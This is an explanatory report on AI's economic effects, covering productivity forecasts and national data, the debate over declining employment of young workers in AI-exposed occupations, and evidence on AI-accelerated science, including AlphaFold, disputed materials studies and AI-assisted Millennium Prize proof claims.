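Daron Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to tasks instead of industries. The gain in TFP is the share of tasks AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on them, as an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu explains. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with other readings of the evidence. Writing out each factor shows where they part:

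TFP gain = tasks exposed × share worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, top of their range |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 68% |
| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 80% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 12.4% |
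| Gain per year | about 0.07 points | 1.24 points |

The top forecast is about 19 times Acemoglu's. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first two rows, which each differ by a factor of about 3.4, while the saving on each task differs by a factor of only 1.5. Aghion and Bunel's range starts at 0.07 points a year, the same as Acemoglu's forecast, and has a median of 0.68.

The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision and is the share of the tasks a machine could do that were cheap enough to automate at the time. Aghion and Bunel use 80 percent to account for falling computing costs. AI prices have since fallen quickly enough that 23 percent looks too low, but cost is only one obstacle. Medical secretaries, for example, use AI far less than exposure scores predict, probably for reasons other than price.

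By workers' own estimates, AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Multiplied by a labour share of 57 percent, that is a TFP gain of about 1.25 percent, nearly twice the 0.66 percent Acemoglu forecast for a whole decade. But this rough calculation assumes that workers estimated correctly and turned every saved minute into output. The developers METR studied were wrong even about whether AI was helping them, and the executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* reported an average gain of just 0.29 percent over three years.

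In the same survey, reported time savings from AI rose by 0.6 percentage points over seven quarters. Even if all of that increase became output, AI would explain only about a third of a point a year of the recent growth in output per hour.

Hulten's formula works for small changes, so it would be a poor guide if AI took over most tasks, and Acemoglu's version doesn't count new products or faster research. The formula also gives a one-time gain in the level of productivity. A 2025 Federal Reserve staff paper raised the possibility that generative AI would be like the light bulb, whose benefit stopped growing once everyone had one (reported in Lichtenberg 2025, *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold*).

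### The national figures

American productivity growth has picked up. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that, according to preliminary official figures, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent that quarter. It has grown 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued early in 2026 that productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025 and that the rising part of the curve had begun. The growth figure depends on how the year is measured. Productivity rose 2.8 percent between the fourth quarters of 2024 and 2025, but average productivity in 2025 was 2.2 percent higher than in 2024, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Growth has since been slower than Brynjolfsson's figure, and the latest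 reading, 2.1 percent over four quarters, is no higher than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. That routine revision is about three times the annual effect that Acemoglu expects from AI.

Growth in output per hour also includes the effect of giving workers more equipment:

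growth in output per hour = growth in TFP + capital's share × growth in capital per hour

If capital's share is 0.4 and the AI boom makes capital per hour grow 1 percentage point a year faster, output per hour grows 0.4 points faster even if firms use their equipment no better than before. The San Francisco Fed therefore also tracks total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Since 2022, this measure has grown more slowly than output per hour.

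The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate, from each series, the probability that the economy is in a period of fast rather than slow productivity growth. At the end of 2025, that probability was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. The two series also diverged from about 1996, early in the computer surge. With data only up to 1997, the model's probabilities were rising but uncertain, and TFP gave the weaker signal then too. The low TFP reading is therefore not strong evidence against a boom, but it isn't evidence for one either, because building data centres that never paid off would produce the same divergence.

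Other explanations fit the timing better than AI does. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports that productivity growth rose from about 1.3 percent a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4 percent after 2022, and attributes most of the increase to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that had adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but their adoption explained little of the national pickup. Carollo and colleagues also judged that AI's effect was small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

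### Tests for a growth explosion

A few AI researchers and economists expect much more than a return to the growth of the 1990s. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed ways to tell whether such a change is approaching. He defined a "singularity" as a point after which improvements in computing and AI feed on each other and economic growth keeps rising. Whether it could happen depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, here between information capital, such as computers and software, and ordinary inputs such as labour. If it is above 1, machines can replace people easily enough that capital earns a growing share of income and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, as in Demirer and colleagues' estimate for coding, the work only people can do limits growth.

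The first two of Nordhaus's six tests for an approaching singularity are whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether capital's share of income is approaching 100 percent, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper. Nordhaus found that productivity growth was slowing and concluded that no singularity was likely before 2100.

The second test has since moved in the expected direction. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in American business fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But it has been falling since about 2000, when it was a little over 60 percent, and at that pace it would take more than a century to reach zero. Productivity growth has risen from its low in the 2010s but has not accelerated year after year. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the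 economic singularity*, which follows similar series and also looks for sharply higher interest rates, reported no decisive evidence of a transformation.

These tests can reject the claim that a transformation is under way, but they can't rule out a later one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic working paper, models three paths to 2030. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the main numbers. If AI does 4 percent of tasks, GDP is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. At 12 percent, it is 8.3 percent larger, and at nearly a third, 32 percent larger. In the last case, GDP grows 15 percent a year by 2030. The gain per task rises with the number of tasks AI does, which Acemoglu's simple multiplication doesn't allow.

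| Forecast | Effect per year | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | +0.07 points | TFP growth |
| Congressional Budget Office | +0.1 points | TFP growth |
| Aghion and Bunel, median | +0.68 points | TFP growth |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | +1.0 to 1.2 points | Growth in output per hour |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4 to 5 percent | Total GDP growth |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 10 to 15 percent | Total GDP growth |
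| Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI investor and essayist | 30 percent or more | Total GDP growth |

The Congressional Budget Office and Anthropic figures come from BMO, a bank, which notes that Anthropic had lowered its estimate from 1.8 points. The last three rows come from *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026).

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's capabilities to keep growing very fast but think economic growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years. The economy would double in that time if it grew 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times in 30.

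They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, since automation could remove the limit that a fixed workforce sets on growth. But five conditions would all have to hold. AI would have to automate work quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods. Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. And AI would have to speed up technological progress by automating research.

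The second condition is the least obvious. When a product becomes cheap, people usually spend a smaller part of their income on it and more on whatever remains scarce. Suppose automated industries grow 30 percent a year and the rest grow 2 percent. If each gets half of all spending, the economy grows 16 percent. If the automated industries' share falls to a tenth, the economy grows 4.8 percent, although the machines are improving as fast as before.

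Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that a tenfold acceleration in economic growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour. In many growth models, doubling the number of workers and machines more than doubles output, because more workers also produce more ideas. Human populations can't grow fast enough to exploit this for long, but a workforce of AI systems could. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none clearly rules out explosive growth.

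How much automation that takes again depends on bottlenecks. In a model built by Epoch AI, growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks, while Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 within software development. Epoch finds that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration, but it calls the speed of growth in its simulations too aggressive to be plausible.

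Much of the disagreement about growth remains even when people assume the same AI progress. Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 experienced forecasters and 401 members of the public to predict growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Even assuming rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected growth above 4 percent a year, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*.

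Moll and Imas have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win and still be badly wrong about growth, since 10 percent growth would be at least double their baseline.

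## Has AI reduced employment in the occupations most exposed to it?

To speed up growth as much as Erdil and Besiroglu think possible, AI would have to take over much of the work that people do now. An early sign would be falling employment in the jobs AI does best. In a large sample of American payrolls, total employment in those jobs was still rising in mid-2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with young people's employment in other jobs. Economists disagree about how much of that gap AI caused.

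### Scoring and comparing occupations

To look for AI's effect on jobs, economists first have to decide which jobs it could affect. The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They had people and GPT-4 label the tasks that O*NET lists for each occupation. A task counts as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. It counts as indirectly exposed if that would require extra software built around the model. In simplified form:

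exposure = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × indirectly exposed tasks) / all tasks

An occupation with 20 tasks, of which 8 are directly and 6 indirectly exposed, scores (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55.

A high exposure score doesn't mean that AI will replace the worker. A firm whose staff work faster may employ fewer of them, or it may cut prices, sell more and hire more people. These scores also match actual use of AI only loosely, so a study's result can depend on which measure is used, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out.

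Researchers then rank occupations by score and compare the change in employment since ChatGPT's release in the exposed ones with the change in the rest:

estimated effect = change in exposed occupations − change in less exposed occupations

This subtraction removes the effect of a recession that cuts hiring equally everywhere, but not the effect of a shock that hits exposed occupations harder. Exposed occupations pay better, employ more graduates, are easier to do from home and expanded more during the pandemic, so shocks unrelated to AI could affect them differently. The method works only if employment in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which researchers check by looking at the years before ChatGPT. It can also exaggerate the number of jobs lost. If someone who would have become a junior analyst takes a restaurant job instead, employment falls in the exposed group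 and rises in the comparison group, so the gap widens by two jobs even though total employment is unchanged.

### The gap among young workers

The most cited study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4 percent, so the study reports no widespread displacement.

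Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure comes straight from those two numbers:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Among the younger workers, the exposed occupations had 57 percent of the jobs in 2022, so their decline reduced the group's employment by about 6 percent. Growth in other occupations offset most of that loss, leaving the group's employment down about 2 percent. Since these younger workers are less than a tenth of the sample, the jobs lost in exposed occupations were at most about 0.6 percent of all jobs in the sample.

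The shortfall has widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Many articles still quote 13 percent for July 2025, but that figure comes from the first version of the paper, which used a different method, so comparing it with the new 19 percent overstates the change. The older method compared occupations within the same firm. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations, those within-firm estimates still pointed to a decline but became less precise and more sensitive to the choice of sample.

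The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay hardly changed in either group, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. Business Today's *US jobs paradox* reports that the job site Indeed found exposed jobs had gained a 5.7 percent premium in advertised pay since ChatGPT's release, or 2.4 percent after allowing for seniority. The premium was much smaller for entry-level jobs, which fits the payroll evidence that employers still want experienced staff.

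### Interest rates and over-hiring

Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet objected that interest rates were to blame, Fortune (2026) reported. They found that job postings had fallen further in exposed occupations than in others, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and while the Federal Reserve was raising rates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in the factor each explanation involves. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the records since 2018. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

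| Allowing for | Difference in growth | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 points | −19 to +3 |

Accounting for interest rates makes no difference, partly because the occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies and other office employers.

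Over-hiring is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Early in the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed ones, and by mid-2020 this relative employment was about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, and relative employment has since fallen about another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a correction of over-hiring should have stopped at the old level. They also find much the same gap when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious.

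Their figures also imply that the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT arrived. Exposed occupations lost ground at about 5.5 points a year from mid-2020 to November 2022, and at a little under 5 points a year afterwards. If AI caused the later decline, its effect must have begun just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding, and been about as large each year. That is possible, but a single cause across both periods would produce the same pattern. Morgan Frank and colleagues also found that AI-exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT.

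### Remote work

Working from home is one possible cause that spans both periods. Junior staff learn by watching and asking colleagues, so a firm whose staff often work from home has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken this for an effect of AI, because the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. They compared occupations, regions and firms using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million online job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

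The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* reports that the falling share of early-career workers among new hires was more closely linked to remote work than to AI. The timing supports this finding, since the share began to fall in early 2022 in four countries at once.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could to the ADP records. Unlike Lambert and Schindler, they found that exposure to AI still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires after allowing for remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified people as junior by their role, whereas payroll records contain actual ages. The gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and file clerks, which remote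 work can't explain directly.

The two explanations may be compatible. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, David Deming suggests that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that people pass to each other as files and messages. AI can handle work in that form. Firms that adopted remote work were also more likely to adopt generative AI later. If Deming is right, the decline would have started before AI and AI would have prolonged it, so comparing occupations could not cleanly separate the effects of remote work and AI.

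### Degrees and new graduates

Controlling for education halves the estimate, the largest change from any control in the table, and leaves an interval that just includes zero. In a second sample of firms, followed since 2021, it cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6.

Whether to adjust for education depends on how AI works. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI is best at what they call codified knowledge, the kind taught in textbooks and courses, and weaker at what people learn on the job. If that is why young graduates are losing out, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' learning, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, failing to adjust would wrongly attribute the effect to AI. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. The data can't narrow that range much, because no occupation in the least exposed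 fifth has more than 35 percent of workers with degrees.

Studying only graduates avoids part of this problem. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, ranks new graduates by how exposed their college major is to AI. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates shifted to lower-paying sectors. Because everyone in the comparison has a degree, a general drop in demand for graduates couldn't explain these declines, though a slump among technology companies could.

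The 13 percent drop in earnings is consistent with the flat base pay in the ADP records, because payroll data show what a given kind of job pays, while the Census figures measure what graduates earn in whatever job they find. A computer science graduate who ends up in retail lowers the Census measure but not the ADP one.

The most direct evidence comes from records of how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user delegates a task to the model or collaborates with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell about 10 percent for each additional standard deviation of delegation, but did not fall with collaboration. The effect shrank steadily with age. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

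But the classification of conversations is unreliable. In a Washington Center for Equitable Growth paper, Bick and colleagues compared four measures of which tasks people use AI for, three of them from chat logs, and found that no two had a correlation above 0.4. Because the software is biased towards generic tasks such as editing, its errors could create a pattern, whereas random errors would normally hide one.

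### How far the gap extends

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues made the same comparison for 2022 to 2024 using the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey.

| Sector | Gap in ADP records | Gap in Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
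| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

Nationally, the gap was about a sixth as large, and its interval included zero. The two sources give similar results for office-based industries but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Some of the difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau estimates immigration, which altered the survey's weights. Without weights, the national gap is 4.7 points.

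The difference may arise because large firms use AI more, so a sample full of them would show AI's effects most strongly. Young people whom large firms turn away may also find similar work at small or new firms outside the sample, in which case the gap would partly reflect movement between employers.

Other national data are just as mixed. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found that unemployment had risen less for workers in exposed occupations than for others. Moder and Pommer, in *AI and the US labour market*, used a different score, meant to measure the risk that AI will replace workers rather than just help them. By their count, employment in high-risk American jobs such as graphic design fell by more than 4 percent between 2019 and 2025, while employment in low-risk jobs such as electrician grew 13 percent. But their comparison starts three years before ChatGPT, so it also includes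 the effects of the pandemic and other changes in those years.

Revelio Labs (2026), which sells workforce data, reports that demand for new employees in the most exposed occupations has fallen 36 percent since November 2022 relative to the least exposed. It also finds that headcount grew 27 percent at companies that had adopted AI successfully. Growing companies can more easily afford new tools, so this growth doesn't show that AI creates jobs.

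The clearest null result comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to government records. The survey recorded who used chatbots and whose employer encouraged it, so they could compare users with non-users instead of relying on exposure scores. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out effects larger than about 1 percent. But their data end in 2024, when chatbots were weaker and the American gap was smaller. The earnings of people in work are also weak evidence about applicants whom firms never hired.

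According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's March 2026 study found little difference in unemployment between workers exposed to AI and other workers. It also found a 14 percent fall in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 found jobs in exposed occupations, but that fall was only marginally significant.

Employers' accounts conflict. Few of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen AI affect employment. Yet American companies cited AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas reported in Business Today. That was about 22 percent of all announced cuts and more than twice the AI-attributed total for all of 2025, though it would amount to fewer than one American job in a thousand. Brookings adds that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming a hiring freeze on AI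 than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

### The same years after the PC and the internet

All of these comparisons set one group of workers beside another. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, instead compared the whole labour market with its own past. It measured how far the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, moved after each technology arrived. The usual measure is an index of dissimilarity:

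D = ½ · Σ |share now − share at the start|

The sum covers all occupations. If office clerks fall from 10 to 9 percent of workers and nurses rise from 2 to 3 percent, D is 1 percent, because one worker in a hundred would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by Budget Lab researchers, covers the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster in that period than in the same stretch after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. A later Brookings review, from 2026, found that the mix changed over three years at a pace similar to that after 1984 and 1996, the start dates for computers and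 the internet, and that the pace had not picked up since ChatGPT's release.

Those start dates are fairer to AI than they might seem, because computers were already well established in offices by 1984. AI has reached more workers than computers had by then, but workers use it lightly, which would explain why the mix of occupations has changed no faster.

The index is also too coarse to settle the argument about young workers. In the ADP sample, the share of 22-to-25-year-olds' jobs that were in exposed occupations fell from 57 to about 52 percent. A shift of that size among young workers would move the index for the whole workforce by at most about half a point. The researchers say their method would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one.

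Brookings reports that the mix of occupations changed more between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but less than in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, when Americans left farms for factories and then offices.

### Telephone operators

A single occupation that a machine eliminated shows more clearly who bears the loss. Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, this was one of the most common jobs for American women, employing about 2 percent of all working women aged 16 to 25. Mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves, dated from the 1880s, but AT&T, the dominant telephone company, began to adopt it only in the late 1910s and took decades to finish (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*).

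AT&T converted its exchanges city by city, often switching all of a smaller city's subscribers to dial phones at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to date the change in 2,846 cities, 261 of which had switched by 1940. They could then compare cities of similar size whose employment, marriage and school enrolment had followed similar trends beforehand.

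AI offers no such experiment, because ChatGPT became available in every American city on the same day. The nearest equivalent is to compare states by how much people there use Claude. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and fell least in the states that use it least. The high-use states probably also have more technology companies, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of a technology slump.

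When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. Because turnover was high, the switch may have removed an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts of young women. But later cohorts were as likely to be employed as before, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that they earned much less. These women became secretaries and typists, or took lower-paid jobs in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Employment recovered less in manufacturing cities and where the Depression had cut demand.

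The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later they were less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that hadn't converted, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to leave the workforce.

So far, the pattern with AI is the reverse. Experienced workers have kept their jobs, and any loss falls on people trying to start. One reason may be that dial phones eliminated an operator's whole job in a day, while AI does parts of many jobs, so an employer can respond by leaving vacancies unfilled. Young women in the 1930s could also turn to typing and other clerical work, which dial phones didn't automate. That work is among the most exposed to AI, so a young person who can't become a junior programmer may find the nearest alternatives shrinking too.

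Carollo and colleagues reviewed the research for the Federal Reserve and judged AI's effects on the labour market so far "small and somewhat mixed". If AI did cause most of the gap among young workers, the first job losses came within about four years, in every region of the country. That would be faster than AT&T's city-by-city conversion. But the cause is unsettled, and the occupational mix is changing about as fast as it did after the PC, so it is too early to say that workers are adjusting to AI differently than they did to earlier technologies.

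To measure the operators' losses, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in the next census, ten years later. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT came out will be in their early thirties in 2032, and their jobs and earnings then will show whether missing a first job delayed their careers or changed them permanently.

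## Is AI speeding up scientific discovery?

Baily and colleagues note that scientists and researchers are among the occupations most exposed to AI. AI's effect on their work matters more for long-run growth than its effect on customer support or accounting. Faster accounting raises output once, while faster invention can keep growth higher for longer by giving every industry more new ideas to use each year.

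By December 2026, there was strong evidence that AI was speeding up discovery in mathematics and in one part of biology, the prediction of protein shapes. Elsewhere, scientists who use AI publish more, but the figures for science as a whole show no clear rise in discoveries.

### Why growth has needed ever more researchers

The usual baseline is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They split growth into two parts:

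growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5 percent a year. Individual products show the same pattern. Keeping Moore's law going takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Corn and soybean breeders did more than 20 times as much seed research in 2009 as in 1969, yet yields rose at about the same pace. Bloom and his coauthors estimated the researcher counts by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

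Falling 5 percent a year, research productivity halves about every 13 years. If AI doubled every researcher's output overnight and ideas kept getting harder to find at the same rate, research productivity would be back at its starting point about 13 years later. The economy would be permanently richer, but growth would have returned to its old path, so a lasting rise in the growth rate would require AI to keep improving.

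AI would also have to do more than earlier research tools did, because research productivity kept falling through the decades when scientists got computers, the internet and cheap DNA sequencing. Baily and colleagues sort research tools by whether they improve observation (microscopes and telescopes), analysis, communication (the printing press and word processor) or the organisation of research. Generative AI could help with all four, for example by repairing imperfect telescope images or drafting grant applications. But Baily and colleagues add that the gains from earlier machine learning may be fading, so generative AI may have to match those gains just to keep growth at its current rate.

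### Laboratory claims that did not hold up

The study that seemed to answer this question most directly is no longer usable as evidence. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that had given 1,018 materials scientists an AI design tool in randomly timed waves. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and that product innovation rose 17 percent. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

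In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or validity of the data in Toner-Rodgers's paper, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Toner-Rodgers had already left the university.

Two other well-known claims about materials come from papers that *Nature* published in November 2023. Their results are real, but how to interpret them is disputed. In the first paper, Google DeepMind described GNoME, a neural network that estimates the energy of a proposed crystal. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of competing compounds has lower energy. The researchers checked promising candidates with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and trained the network on the results. GNoME proposed 2.2 million crystals, of which DeepMind listed about 380,000 as the most stable, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before. Other laboratories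 had independently made 736 of the proposed structures.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two materials chemists, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful at once. A stability calculation doesn't show how to make a crystal or whether it would be useful.

The second paper described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed and heated powders, software identified the products from their X-ray patterns, and the system then chose the next recipe. The A-Lab team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempts in 17 days. Josh Leeman, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and other chemists reanalysed the products and concluded that none was new.

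Critics of the A-Lab mainly objected that its analysis didn't properly account for disorder. The predicted crystals had each element in its own fixed position, but in real materials two elements often share positions at random. Many of the "new" compounds were probably known materials of this kind, and the software couldn't reliably tell the difference. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could have done a better analysis but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots worked quickly, but the automated identification of what they had made failed, and that step still required experts.

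In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, much of the work was done before Claude was involved, and outsiders can't easily tell how much Claude added.

### AlphaFold

The best-established success is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict shapes that had been measured but withheld from contestants, and most of its predictions were nearly as accurate as experiments. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predictions for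 more than 200 million proteins, compared with the about 200,000 shapes biologists had measured in five decades.

DeepMind counts more than 3 million AlphaFold users, but that figure measures adoption, not the effect on later research. The best available figures on that effect come from the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. It found that researchers using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures, and that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research connected with it. Ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold first, so some of the difference could have existed without it. Still, the results suggest that predictions led to more experiments, partly because a predicted shape helps researchers interpret X-ray measurements.

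Few fields could quickly repeat AlphaFold's success. It learned from about 170,000 measured protein structures that biologists had been depositing in a public database since 1971, and the protein-prediction contest gave researchers an agreed way to test predictions. Materials science has no equally uniform collection of experimental results.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones. Thousands of wrong arguments from an AI system then do little harm, because Lean rejects them. Open problems are also better evidence than mathematics tests, whose scores have a maximum.

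In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians solved one over the next 26 years, and then AI-assisted work produced four major claims about the others in under eleven weeks.

| Problem | Announced in 2026 | What the proof covers | State of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | September 8 | Two of the four official versions | Passed Lean; the written proof differs from the code |
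| Yang–Mills | October 26 | That the theory exists mathematically, but not the "mass gap" | Five outside physicists accept the Lean proof; the written proof was still secret in November |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 20 | The whole problem | Two Lean organisations certified it; no person had read it all |
| Navier–Stokes, no outside force | November 20 | The version many experts care about most | A data file needed for a key step was missing at release |

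The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. OpenAI's proof starts with a fluid at rest and builds a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it speeds up. The terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force on the fluid stays smooth.

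According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), around 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem and found the proof 88 hours after the first copy started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean. The official problem allows an outside force in the versions that require proving a breakdown, so Scientific American judged the problem solved as written, but not in the form many experts have in mind.

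Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

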